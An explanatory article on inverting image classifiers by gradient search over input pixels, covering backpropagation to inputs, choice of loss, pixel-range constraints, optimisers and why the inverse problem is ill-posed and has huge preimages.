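# Inverting a neural network's prediction by gradient search over input images, and why the problem is ill-posed and non-convex

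## What it means to invert a classifier's prediction

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a number for each of several categories, such as "cat" or "ship". Inverting a prediction means choosing the numbers first, then looking for a picture that makes the classifier return them. The usual method is a gradient search. It starts from some image, often a blank one or random noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the output, adjusts all the pixels slightly to bring the output closer to the chosen numbers, and repeats. The classifier stays the same throughout. Researchers have known the method since 1986 and have used it mostly to find out what a network has learned. It has two persistent difficulties: many different images can produce the same output, and the search can get stuck at an image that does not produce the chosen one. Even when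 a search succeeds, the image often looks like noise to a person.

### From pixels to probabilities

To a computer, an image is a list of numbers. A colour image 32 pixels wide and 32 pixels high has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 of them, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The set of all possible inputs is the input space. It has one dimension for each number in the list, so an image of this size is one point in a 3,072-dimensional space.

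A classifier is a function f from points in that space to class scores, one for each category. Another name for these scores is logits. In the simplest case, a linear classifier, each score is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant, the bias. Batra, in a set of lecture slides, works through a toy example with four pixels and three classes. The pixel values are 56, 231, 24 and 2, the weights for "cat" are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0, and the bias is 1.1. The cat score is therefore

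0.2 × 56 − 0.5 × 231 + 0.1 × 24 + 2.0 × 2 + 1.1 = −96.8.

The same sum with the other weights gives 437.9 for "dog" and 60.75 for "ship", so the prediction is "dog". A deep network stacks many layers of such sums, with a simple non-linear function after each, and can have millions of weights. Training adjusts the weights until the scores fit a large collection of labelled pictures. The weights then stay fixed, and Lu, Kita and Nishikawa (1999) point out in *Inverting Feedforward Neural Networks Using Linear and Nonlinear Programming* that this makes the network a single mapping from inputs to outputs.

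Scores can be any size and can be negative. The softmax function turns them into class probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ),

where sᵢ is the score of class i and the sum runs over all the classes. A Calvin University course page compares the scores to the skill of players and the probabilities to their chances of winning: equal skill means even odds. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Now suppose the second and third scores fall to −3 and −4 while the first stays at 2. The first probability jumps to 0.99, although nothing about the picture has become more typical of the first class by that class's own score. So it makes a difference whether a search aims at a score or at a probability.

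### Loss, gradient and backpropagation

A search needs a measure of how far it still has to go. That measure is the loss, a single number that shrinks as the output approaches the target. A common choice is the squared error,

L(x) = ½ Σₖ (fₖ(x) − tₖ)²,

where x is the input image, fₖ(x) is the k-th output and tₖ is the value wanted for it. The loss is zero exactly when every output equals its target.

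The gradient of the loss is the list of its derivatives, one for each quantity allowed to vary. Each derivative is the rate at which the loss changes when that quantity changes and the others stay fixed. A score also has a gradient. In the four-pixel example, the derivatives of the cat score are the four cat weights, so raising the second pixel by 1 lowers the score by 0.5, and raising the fourth by 1 increases it by 2. A gradient with respect to the pixel values, with the weights held fixed, is called an input gradient. In a deep network, the input gradient of a score differs from image to image, and near any one image it gives a linear approximation to the score.

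Working out these derivatives one pixel at a time would be very slow. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, described a procedure that obtains them all in two passes. The forward pass runs the input through the network and records the activity of every unit. The backward pass begins with the error at the output and uses the chain rule of calculus to carry derivatives down, layer by layer. Write δⱼ for the derivative of the loss with respect to the total input of unit j, aᵢ for the activity of unit i in the layer below, and wⱼᵢ for the weight between them. Then

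∂L/∂wⱼᵢ = δⱼ aᵢ and ∂L/∂aᵢ = Σⱼ δⱼ wⱼᵢ.

Training uses the left-hand formula to change the weights, and the right-hand formula only to carry the calculation down to the next layer. At the bottom of the network the units are the pixels, so the right-hand formula gives the input gradient. Backpropagation can therefore also compute how to change the input, with almost no extra mathematics.

### Three versions of the problem

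Solving an inverse problem means inferring a cause from its effect, as when a hospital scanner's software reconstructs a slice of the body from X-ray measurements. For a classifier, it means finding an input x such that f(x) = t, where f is the fixed function the classifier computes and t is a target output. The set of all such inputs is called the preimage of t, and it is usually very large.

In this plain version, the target is a specific value, such as a score of 10 for "cat", a probability of 0.9, or a whole vector of outputs. The squared error above is the natural loss, and the search stops when the output is close enough to the target.

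Activation maximisation drops the target value and pushes a score as high as it will go. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, did this with a network trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They searched for the image I that maximises

S(I) − λ‖I‖²,

where S is the score of the chosen class, ‖I‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values, and λ sets how heavily large values count against the image. Some limit of this sort is necessary. In the four-pixel example the cat score grows for as long as the fourth pixel grows, so without a limit there is no best image at all. Simonyan and colleagues maximised the score and not the softmax probability, because a search can raise a probability by pushing the other classes down. They tried the probability as well, and the pictures were less distinct.

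The remaining version takes its target from inside the network. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, ran a real photograph x₀ through a network, recorded the vector of activities Φ₀ at some layer, and searched for an image that gives the same vector. Their loss is

‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖².

A solution exists here, since the photograph is one. The other images that share its vector differ from the photograph in ways that show what information the layer has lost. According to *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), such work finds photographic detail in the early layers and progressively more invariant content in the deeper ones, which stays the same when, say, the object shifts or the light changes. The paper also cautions that a reconstruction partly reflects the assumptions about natural images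 built into the inversion method. If the chosen layer is the last one, its activities are the class scores, so the problem is again to match an output.

Papers from the 1980s and 1990s use "inversion" for matching an output, while Mahendran and Vedaldi reserve the word for matching an activity vector. These searches all differ from a "model inversion attack", which *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) and *Robust Privacy* (2026) describe as an attempt to reconstruct private training data from a model, such as a recognisable picture of someone's face.

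### Williams's spelling network

Williams, who co-wrote the backpropagation paper, saw almost immediately that the procedure could also be applied to inputs. *Inverting A Connectionist Network Mapping By Back-Propagation of Error* (Williams, 1986) describes a network as relating an input pattern, a set of weights and an output pattern, and points out that any two of these can be used to solve for the third. The table below lists the possibilities he gave and adds the common name for each.

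| Given | Solve for | Using | Everyday name |
|---|---|---|---|
| input pattern, weights | output pattern | forward propagation | prediction |
| input pattern, output pattern | weights | back-propagation learning | training |
| output pattern, weights | input pattern | back-propagation input adjustment | inversion |

Williams demonstrated inversion on spelling rather than images. NETtalk, a text-to-speech network by Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg, took in seven characters at a time and gave the phoneme, or speech sound, of the middle one. Williams built a much smaller version with a window of three characters, eight possible characters and nine phonemes. He trained it on seven words (can, car, con, wan, war, was and won) until it made essentially no mistakes, then froze the weights. To invert the network, he supplied a phoneme and searched for letters that would produce it.

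Each possible character had its own input unit at each position in the window. Williams set all the units of an unknown position to the same value, typically 0.1, so that no letter was favored at the start. He then adjusted these values, typically in 50 steps that each subtracted 0.1 times the gradient. By then the output matched the target phoneme well, and he chose the letter whose unit had the highest value. The search itself returned a mixture of partly active letters, which this rule converted into a spelling. A search over pixels has no equivalent set of letters to round its result to.

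The first three runs spelled "can", "car" and "con". In the runs that produced "car" and "con", the consonants were already fixed and the target was the vowel sound the two words share. Both a and o were correct answers for that target, and the fixed consonants determined which one each run produced.

In the other four runs, Williams presented the phonemes of a word one at a time, and after each one he shifted the letter values one place to the left and continued the search from those values. This made the vowels hard to determine, because the first two sounds of "car" and "con" are identical and only the final consonant differs. In every run, the correct vowel clearly became the strongest candidate once he presented that consonant, even though the search could no longer use the vowel's own phoneme.

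Williams cautioned that the network was small and the problems simple, and that it remained to be seen whether a much larger network would behave the same way. He also noted that inversion and learning are instances of the same mathematical problem, which is in general underdetermined, meaning that more than one answer can satisfy the conditions. One must then either impose several conditions at once or accept a solution near a given starting point. His sequential runs did some of both, because each phoneme added a condition and each search began where the last had stopped.

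Linden and Kindermann (1989), in *Inversion of multilayer nets*, extended the method to arbitrary continuous multilayer networks, again by minimising a squared error over the input. They reported that the solution for a given target is not unique and depends on the starting point in input space. Lu and colleagues later explained that the loss measures only the error at the output, so inputs that match the target equally well have the same loss, and with the step settings fixed, the starting point largely determines which one the search finds.

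Linden and Kindermann came up with the idea independently of Williams, as Linden recalled in an August 1992 Usenet post, *Re: Network Inversion*. They tried it on handwritten digits and found that it easily produced counterexamples very close to the boundary between two classes. These were useful because a person could label them correctly and add them to the training set, which would move the boundary. The method soon became a standard tool. *The Algorithm* (Mache, 1995), a page from the manual of the SNNS network simulator, documents it as a built-in function, and *Inversion of feedforward neural networks* (Jensen, Reed and colleagues, 1999), a survey, covers uses in sonar analysis and power system security.

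### Why researchers want these images

Interpretability research tries to explain how trained networks work. For image models, the most obvious method is to collect the photographs that activate a given unit most strongly. But these photographs contain many things at once, so a unit that responds strongly to pictures of dogs on lawns may be responding to the dog or to the grass. Gradient search starts from an image that contains neither and adds only what raises the response. *Feature Visualization* (Olah and Schubert, 2017) describes the resulting images as idealised examples of what a network, or a part of one, responds to.

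Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, illustrate the difference using Stable Diffusion, which is an image generator rather than a classifier. They studied features, which are directions in the network's internal activity that ideally each represent one concept. The pictures that most strongly activated one feature had no object or texture in common. The optimised images showed coloured strokes running from top left to bottom right, which made it clear that the pictures shared a diagonal layout. The optimised images also raised the feature's activation to 10.6, compared with only 3 to 4 in ordinary operation. The higher activation could mean that the optimised images are very pure examples of the feature, or that the search has reached a region where ordinary images never occur. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic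 Interpretability*, describe a recurring trade-off: pictures retrieved from a dataset look natural but may activate the feature only weakly, while optimised ones activate it strongly but may be unrecognisable.

If optimised images show what causes a unit to respond, people who study them should be able to predict how the response changes when part of a picture is covered. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* tested this by showing participants two versions of a picture, each with a different square covered, and asking which cover changed the unit's response more. With the optimised images available, participants were right about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is some insight, but much less than the precise causal information that advocates had promised.

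One reason to invert a whole classifier is safety. In *Inverting Neural Networks*, Pattichis, Janampa and colleagues (2026) argue that the images mapped to a class should contain reasonable features of that class. If they don't, an attacker could use unrelated images to obtain the class, and the developer has a reason to retrain the network on those images with correct labels. They inverted several networks trained to read handwritten digits, with accuracies of up to 99.8%. The networks assigned every generated image a probability of at least 0.9 for the chosen digit. The images from the simplest network, which had a single layer, somewhat resembled digits, but those from all the larger networks looked random.

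## How the gradient search changes an image step by step

For a fixed classifier f and a chosen target t, the search repeats the short loop below, whether t is a score, a probability or a vector of activities.

1. Choose a starting image x₀.
2. Forward pass: run the current image xₙ through the network.
3. Compute the loss L(xₙ).
4. Backward pass: carry the derivatives down to the pixels to get the input gradient ∇L(xₙ).
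5. Update all the pixels at once: xₙ₊₁ = xₙ − η∇L(xₙ), where η is the step size.
6. Bring any pixel value outside the permitted range, say 0 to 1, back inside it.
7. Stop if the output is close enough to the target or the steps have run out. Otherwise go back to step 2.

Each step subtracts the gradient of the loss because the gradient points in the direction where the loss rises fastest. A search that maximises a score adds the score's gradient instead. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) note in their survey of activation maximisation, *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, that researchers choose the step size by trial and error.

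Starting images and stopping rules vary. The SNNS simulator that Mache documents starts with the same value at every input and stops when the distance between output and target falls below a preset limit. Nguyen and colleagues describe starting from a random image and stopping after a set number of steps, or earlier if the activation passes a threshold. Simonyan and colleagues started from an image of zeros, which represented the average training image because they had trained their network on data centred on zero. They added that average back to the result at the end.

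### The input gradient of a small network

Most of the work in the loop happens in the backward pass. Consider a network with two pixels, two hidden units and one score. The hidden units use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero:

z₁ = x₁ − x₂, z₂ = 2x₁ + x₂,

h₁ = max(0, z₁), h₂ = max(0, z₂),

s = 3h₁ + 0.5h₂.

A pixel affects the score through both hidden units. The chain rule multiplies the derivatives along each route and adds the routes together:

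∂s/∂x₁ = 3·m₁·1 + 0.5·m₂·2,

∂s/∂x₂ = 3·m₁·(−1) + 0.5·m₂·1,

where mᵢ is the derivative of the ReLU: 1 if zᵢ is positive and 0 if it is negative. At the image (2, 1), both units are on, the score is 5.5 and the input gradient is (4, −2.5). At (1, 2), the first unit is off, the score is 2 and the gradient is (1, 0.5). So raising the second pixel lowers the score at one image and increases it at the other.

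Deeper networks follow the same pattern. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) write the gradient as a product of the weight matrices, with a diagonal matrix of zeros and ones between each pair to record which units are on. These zeros and ones stay the same throughout a flat-sided region of input space, so each score there is exactly a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. The gradient is therefore constant within a region and changes abruptly when the search crosses into another. If every unit in a layer is off, the product is zero and the search has no direction to follow.

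Many image networks also contain max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small patch. Simonyan and colleagues explain that the backward pass sends the whole derivative to the position that held that value and nothing to the others.

The loss enters at the top of this calculation. If gₖ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the score of class k, then

∇L = Σₖ gₖ∇sₖ.

The input gradient of the loss is a weighted sum of the score gradients, and choosing a different loss changes only the weights gₖ.

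### A worked example

Suppose a classifier has two pixels and gives the probability of one class as p = σ(2x₁ − x₂). Here σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) is the sigmoid function, the two-class form of softmax. The target is t = 0.9, the search starts at (0, 0) and the step size is 0.5. The loss is the cross-entropy,

L = −t ln p − (1 − t) ln(1 − p),

which is smallest when p = t. Its derivative with respect to the score s = 2x₁ − x₂ is simply p − t, so the input gradient is (p − 0.9) × (2, −1).

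At the start, the probability p is 0.5 and the gradient is −0.4 × (2, −1) = (−0.8, 0.4). Subtracting half of the gradient moves the image to (0.4, −0.2), where the score is 1 and p is 0.731. The next steps repeat this calculation.

| Step | x₁ | x₂ | Score | Probability | Input gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | (−0.800, 0.400) |
| 1 | 0.400 | −0.200 | 1.000 | 0.731 | (−0.338, 0.169) |
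| 2 | 0.569 | −0.284 | 1.422 | 0.806 | (−0.189, 0.094) |
| 3 | 0.663 | −0.332 | 1.658 | 0.840 | (−0.120, 0.060) |
| limit | 0.879 | −0.439 | 2.197 | 0.900 | (0, 0) |

The steps shrink as the probability nears the target, and the search comes within 0.01 of it after nine steps. A probability of 0.9 requires a score of ln 9, about 2.197. Every step is a multiple of (2, −1), so the search stays on the line through the origin in that direction and converges to the point on it with the required score, (0.879, −0.439). Other images have the same score, and a search from a different start would generally end at one of them.

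### How the loss affects the step

The squared error on the probability, ½(p − t)², has its minimum in the same place, but its derivative with respect to the score is (p − t) × p(1 − p). The extra factor, p(1 − p), is the slope of the sigmoid, which is at most 0.25 and approaches zero as p approaches 0 or 1. This flattening is called saturation. A third choice is to apply the squared error to the score itself, with a target of 2.197. The table compares the three derivatives for a target probability of 0.9.

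| Score | Probability | Squared error on probability | Cross-entropy | Squared error on score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.00005 | −0.00004 | −0.900 | −12.2 |
| −5 | 0.0067 | −0.0059 | −0.893 | −7.2 |
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.4 | −2.2 |
| 5 | 0.9933 | 0.0006 | 0.093 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000005 | 0.100 | 7.8 |

In the top row the output is almost as wrong as it can be, yet the squared error on the probability gives practically no gradient. When the search starts from (−5, 0), where the score is −10, and the step size stays at 0.5, minimizing cross-entropy takes the probability past 0.5 on the fifth step. Minimizing the squared error on the probability takes nearly 10,000 steps. The squared error on the score instead gives gradients too large for this step size, so the search overshoots by more each time. It converges only if the step size is below 0.4.

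The same thing happens with many classes. For a softmax output with cross-entropy, the weights are gₖ = pₖ − tₖ. Nguyen and colleagues compare the gradient of a class probability,

∇pᵢ = pᵢ(∇sᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ∇sⱼ),

with the gradient of its logarithm, which is the same expression without the factor pᵢ in front. If a network with 1,000 classes starts with all its scores equal, that factor is 0.001.

In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) tested how the choice of loss affects the search for adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that the network misclassifies them. They minimised the size of the change plus a weighted loss that rewards the wrong class, and tried seven such losses on 1,000 handwritten-digit problems. One loss measured how far the target class's probability fell below the highest probability among the other classes, and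 another used scores instead of probabilities. With target classes picked at random and the same method of keeping pixels in range, the probability version succeeded 44% of the time and the score version 100%. For the hardest target classes, the figures were 18% and 100%.

They blamed saturation. Along the straight line from the original digit to the adversarial example, the target score rose almost linearly, so the probability followed an S-shaped curve that was nearly flat at the start. They reported an average gradient of about 2⁻²⁰, or one millionth, at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example, so no single value of c suits both. They give these figures for a loss they list as cross-entropy, but their explanation treats its gradient as that of the probability itself. An ordinary cross-entropy would have a large gradient at the original image, where p − t is close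 to −1.

Rounding can also make cross-entropy fail when the target class's probability is close to 1. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, define the margin m as the target score minus the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the other scores, so that the target class's probability is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). Standard code adds e⁻ᵐ to 1. In 32-bit arithmetic the sum rounds to exactly 1 once the margin exceeds about 16.6, and in the 16-bit format bf16 it does so at about 5.5, when the probability is only 0.996. If the desired probability is 1, the derivative for the target score then becomes zero, while the derivatives for the other scores stay positive. Barron and colleagues studied training, but a search over images that used the same code would get the same derivatives and would then only push the other classes' scores down. Their corrected formula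 avoids the addition. A search aiming at a probability of 0.9 stops at a margin of 2.2, well below both thresholds.

### Maximising a score

The penalty that Simonyan and colleagues subtracted from the score, λ‖x‖², has the gradient 2λx, so each update is

xₙ₊₁ = (1 − 2ηλ)xₙ + η∇S(xₙ).

The first term shrinks the whole image slightly towards zero, and the second adds whatever increases the score. For a linear classifier with weights w, the two terms balance at x = w/(2λ). In the four-pixel cat example, λ = 0.5 gives the image (0.2, −0.5, 0.1, 2.0), which is equal to w and has a score of 5.4. Halving λ would double every pixel value.

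Simonyan and colleagues said they preferred scores because a search can raise a probability by suppressing rival classes. This is now the standard explanation, but it may be incomplete. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert also got better-looking images from scores, and suggested that optimising through the softmax may be harder. They tried a mathematically equivalent objective that is usually easier to optimise and saw no improvement. Nguyen and colleagues, however, report good results from the logarithm of the probability, and suspect that the factor pᵢ caused the earlier failures. The question remains open because all of this evidence rests on people's impressions of the images.

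Using scores also has a disadvantage, since a high score for one class doesn't rule out a higher score for another. An image that maximises the score for "hartebeest" is likely to score highly for "impala" as well, because the two antelopes look alike, and Nguyen and colleagues point out that the impala score may even be higher. Likewise, when the search matches a target score, a score of 10 for "cat" makes "cat" the prediction only if no other class scores more.

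Maximisation needs a limit on the image, but matching a finite target score does not. Hein and colleagues proved that if almost any input to a ReLU network is multiplied by a larger and larger number, the probability of some class approaches 1, under the mild condition that no two classes have identical weights within a linear region. The probability never reaches 1, so a search for the largest possible probability has no end point. Neither does a search for the largest possible score, if the score keeps rising as the input is scaled up. When the target is a finite score, the loss and its gradient are both zero at any image that produces it. A target probability of exactly 1 has the same problem as maximisation, because no finite scores produce it.

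A penalty on size and a fixed pixel range are two ways to set a limit. If every pixel must lie between 0 and 1, the set of permitted images is closed and bounded, so a continuous score always has a maximum on it.

### Keeping pixels in range

A matching search must also keep the pixels within their valid range to produce a picture. The solution of the worked example has a negative second pixel. If both pixels must be between 0 and 1, the highest possible score is 2, at (1, 0), where the probability is 0.881, so the search can't reach the target. If it sets negative values to 0 and values above 1 to 1 after each step, it goes to (0.4, 0), then to (0.61, 0), and finally stops at (1, 0).

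This method is called projected gradient descent, or clipping. Carlini and Wagner compared it with two alternatives. They warn that clipping works badly with optimisers that use information from earlier steps, because it changes the image without updating that information. One alternative leaves the image's pixel values unclipped and clips only the copy that goes into the network. But small changes to a pixel value that has drifted well above 1 then have no effect on the output, so its derivative is zero and the search gets no signal that lowering it would help.

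The other alternative is a change of variable. The search adjusts an unrestricted number w for each pixel and computes the pixel as

x = ½(tanh w + 1),

which always lies between 0 and 1. By the chain rule, the derivative for w is the derivative for the pixel times 2x(1 − x). That factor is 0.5 for a mid-grey pixel and about 0.02 for a pixel at 0.99, so nearly black or nearly white pixels move slowly. The tanh removes the hard edge at the price of some saturation. Shaw, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Simplification in Predictive Coding Networks*, use a similar tanh to invert a different kind of network, whose units settle on an answer by repeatedly reducing an energy function. They start from random values so that the same target yields a variety of inputs.

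In Carlini and Wagner's tests, the choice among these three methods mattered less than the choice of loss. With the score-based loss, all three succeeded every time. For random target classes, the average size of the change was 3.41 with projection, 3.47 with tanh and 4.11 with clipping inside the objective.

An image file stores each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, which further constrains the search. Carlini and Wagner searched over continuous values and rounded at the end. When rounding spoiled a result, they repaired it by changing one pixel at a time, and the repair never failed.

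### Momentum, Adam and Levenberg–Marquardt

Plain gradient descent uses only the current gradient. Momentum replaces it with a running average of recent gradients, which builds up speed in directions that stay the same and cancels out back-and-forth movement. Adam, a widely used optimiser, also adjusts the step separately for each pixel. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (2026) applies it to pictures of text. With g for the input gradient, the update for each pixel is

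m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g,

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²,

x ← x − η m̂/(√v̂ + ε),

where β₁ and β₂ set how quickly the averages forget, m̂ and v̂ are the averages corrected for having started at zero, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. After each update, the method clips the image twice, once to keep it close to the original and once to keep the pixels between 0 and 1.

On the first step m̂ equals g and √v̂ equals the size of g, so every pixel with a gradient well above ε moves by about η, whatever the gradient's size. This helps with saturation, because a gradient of 0.00004 still produces an almost full step when ε has its usual value of 10⁻⁸. A gradient that has rounded to zero still produces no step. Adam can also reach a different solution from plain descent. In the worked example without a pixel range, it moves the two pixels by equal amounts toward (0.732, −0.732), which has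 the same probability of 0.9 as the solution that plain descent finds.

Carlini and Wagner found that plain gradient descent, momentum and Adam produced solutions of the same quality, but Adam was much faster. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert ran Adam for 2,560 steps at a step size of 0.05. They adjusted the strengths of the coarse and fine wave patterns that add up to the image, instead of adjusting its pixels directly. This changes which direction is steepest without moving the minima. They could not tell whether it only speeds up the search or also leads it to different minima.

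The Levenberg–Marquardt algorithm uses more information per step. It needs the Jacobian J, a table of derivatives with one row for each output and one column for each pixel. Near the current image, changing the pixels by Δ changes the outputs by about JΔ. If r is the list of differences between outputs and targets, the step Δ solves

(JᵀJ + λI)Δ = −Jᵀr,

where I is the identity matrix and λ, unrelated to the penalty weight above, is a damping constant. As *Meta-Learning Evolutionary Artificial Neural Networks* explains, the method exploits the fact that the loss is a sum of squares. This lets JᵀJ stand in for the full table of second derivatives. A small λ gives a long step aimed straight at the target, and a large λ gives a short step along the negative gradient.

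In the worked example, with no damping and a score as the target, one step from (0, 0) lands exactly on (0.879, −0.439) because the score is linear. When the target is a probability, the first three steps reach probabilities of 0.832, 0.890 and 0.900. Damping is essential from the saturated start at (−5, 0), where an undamped step would divide by a slope of 0.00005 and raise the score to nearly 20,000.

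*Optimal Input Gain* (2023) warns that the method scales poorly when used for training. Inversion is easier because a digit classifier has only ten outputs, so simple algebra reduces the equation for Δ to a system of ten equations, however many pixels the image has.

Pattichis and colleagues used Levenberg–Marquardt to invert two vision transformers, which process an image as a set of small patches. They started from random images and allowed up to 30 iterations. The method is certain to converge only if it starts close enough to a solution, and a random image may not be. Their procedure therefore runs each final image through the network again and reports an error if the output does not match the target.

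## Why the inverse problem is ill-posed

In 1902 Jacques Hadamard set three conditions for a well-posed problem: a solution exists, there is only one, and it depends continuously on the data, so a small enough change in the data changes the solution only slightly. A problem that fails any of these conditions is ill-posed. Computing a classifier's output for a given image meets all three. In the inverse problem, the data are the target output and the solution is an image. Each condition can fail, and uniqueness almost always does, because a huge number of images give the same output.

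### Targets that no image produces

A target has a solution only if it is in the network's range, the set of outputs that at least one input produces. A softmax classifier can't produce a probability of exactly 0 or 1, because that would require infinite scores. Training labels usually have a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other class, and no image can produce such an output exactly. Limits on pixel values exclude more targets. In the worked example, no pair of pixels between 0 and 1 gives a probability above 0.881.

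A narrow final layer rules out many more target outputs. ResNet-18, an image classifier, reduces each image to 512 numbers, called features, and computes 1,000 class scores as weighted sums of them. The scores therefore lie in a slice of the 1,000-dimensional space that has at most 512 dimensions, and an arbitrary list of 1,000 probabilities will almost certainly fall outside what the network can produce. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (2022) studies this limit in language and translation models. In theory, the limit can prevent a class from ever getting the highest probability, whatever the features are. After checking many public models, the paper concludes that most practitioners need not worry about such classes. If image classifiers are similar, a narrow final layer seldom stops a search that only needs one class to score highest, but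 it makes most targets that specify every probability unreachable.

Using a real image's output as the target guarantees that a solution exists, because that image is one. There is no quick general test for whether any image can produce a given target. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) prove in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* that deciding whether a two-layer ReLU network with a single output can reach every number is NP-hard, so no fast method works for all such networks unless P = NP. A search for an impossible target still returns an image with a loss above zero, but so does a search that stops in a local minimum above zero, and the loss alone does not show which happened.

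### How many images share an output

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common size for classifiers, has 150,528 values. A classifier with 1,000 classes returns 1,000 probabilities, but they add up to 1, so only 999 of them are free. Matching them means solving 999 equations in 150,528 unknowns. Suppose that at every solution, small pixel changes can move the 999 probabilities independently of one another. Mathematicians call such a preimage regular, and the preimage theorem says that it is a smooth surface with

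150,528 − 999 = 149,529

dimensions. If the features allow only 512 independent movements, a target that does have a solution typically has a preimage with at least 150,016 dimensions. Bradshaw (2026), in *What Your Model Threw Away and Why You'll Want It Back*, stresses that this is a counting argument, which holds for any smooth model whatever its architecture. A target for just one probability leaves 150,527 dimensions, by a lemma in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues, 2023). ReLU networks are not smooth where two linear regions meet, but the same count applies inside each region.

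Stored images have whole-number pixel values, so they do not form a smooth surface, but a cruder count leads to the same conclusion. With 8 bits per value, there are 2 to the power 1,204,224 possible images of this size. If the network returns 1,000 32-bit numbers, it has at most 2 to the power 32,000 possible outputs. On average, then, at least 2 to the power 1,172,224 images share each output, though a particular target output may have far fewer, or none.

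Lu and colleagues offer some evidence of what images with the same output look like, from a network that read handwritten ZIP-code digits of 16 × 16 pixels. They recorded its outputs for ten real digits and calculated 300 other images with those outputs, choosing among the solutions by minimising or maximising the total brightness of selected areas. The network accepted all 300 as proper digits, but the researchers could not recognise any of them.

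In the worked example, we can write down the whole preimage. The classifier gives the probability σ(2x₁ − x₂), which equals 0.9 when 2x₁ − x₂ = 2.197. This equation describes a straight line, and every point on it is a correct answer. The search from (0, 0) ended at (0.879, −0.439). A search from (0, −3) starts with a probability of 0.953, so it has to lower the probability, and it ends at (−0.321, −2.839). The two answers differ by (1.2, 2.4), a multiple of (1, 2), and moving in that direction never changes 2x₁ − x₂. Plain gradient descent moves only along (2, −1), at right angles to the line, so the starting point determines which answer the search finds.

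Searches that match a vector of activations inside a network have the same problem. According to *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion* (2026), the target generally defines a class of equivalent inputs, and the starting image, any penalty on the image and the path of the search together determine which one the search finds. A penalty can make the solution unique, but the solution then depends partly on the penalty.

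### What each operation discards

A linear layer discards the part of its input that lies in its null space. Pattichis and Pattichis (2024), in *Understanding Neural Network Systems for Image Analysis using Vector Spaces*, call the null space the "rejected signal space" and split every input into a part that affects the layer's output and a part that does not. The four-pixel classifier outputs only three scores, so it must have at least one null direction. An image with pixel values 59.94, 242.61, 14 and 5.01 gets the same cat, dog and ship scores, up to rounding, as the original image with values 56, 231, 24 and 2.

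Later layers cannot recover information that the first layer discards. *Null Space Properties of Neural Networks with Applications to Image Steganography* (Li and Short, 2024) defines a network's null space as the directions in which any input can be moved without changing the output. For a fully connected ReLU network, Li and Short find that this usually equals the null space of the first weight matrix. Bradshaw recounts that they replaced the null-space part of an image and got an unrecognisable picture that the network classified the same way as the original.

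Other changes leave the output the same only at a particular image. Bradshaw draws this distinction for changes such as rotations, but writes that the two kinds are the same for added pixel values in a ReLU network. The small ReLU network from the account of the input gradient is a counterexample. Its first layer computes x₁ − x₂ and 2x₁ + x₂, and only the zero vector makes both zero, so the layer's null space contains no direction. Yet the images (2, 1) and (2.5, 1.8) both have a score of 5.5, because the last layer adds two hidden values into one number. The first layer's null space can therefore be much smaller than a preimage.

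ReLU discards the size of every negative number. In the same network, the image (1, 2) gives hidden values of 0 and 4. So do (0, 4), (−1, 6) and every other point on a half-line that begins at (4/3, 4/3), because the first unit stays off along all of it. *Analysis of Invariance and Robustness via Invertibility of ReLU-Networks* (Behrmann, Dittmer and colleagues, 2018) describes these preimages in general. For a given layer output, each positive value gives an equation that the input must satisfy, and each zero gives only an inequality. If the equations alone determine the input, the preimage is a single point. Otherwise it is almost always infinite. An infinite preimage is bounded if moving far enough in any direction that leaves the active units unchanged switches on an inactive unit. Otherwise it is unbounded.

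They tested this on the first layer of a network trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. They gave the layer 3,500 units so that a typical image would activate roughly 784 of them. Images that activated at least 784 units had a single-point preimage, and those that activated fewer than about 723 had an unbounded one. Images in between had bounded or unbounded preimages, but the bounded ones allowed only imperceptible changes to the image. "Unbounded" here ignores the limits on pixel values, which would make every preimage bounded but usually not a single point. So even a layer with more than four times as many units as pixels lost information about some images. In another network, whose first layer had just 100 units, they turned a picture of a 3 into a 6 and into a 4 without changing any first-layer value.

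A ReLU layer maps different inputs to different outputs only if its active units determine the input in every linear region. Froese and colleagues prove that checking this condition is coNP-complete, so a fast general test for it is as unlikely as one for their question about outputs.

Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each patch and discards where in the patch it was. A patch containing 7, 3, 1 and 0 becomes 7, as does any other patch whose largest value is 7. Average pooling keeps only the mean, so averaging a 7 × 7 grid discards 48 of its 49 dimensions.

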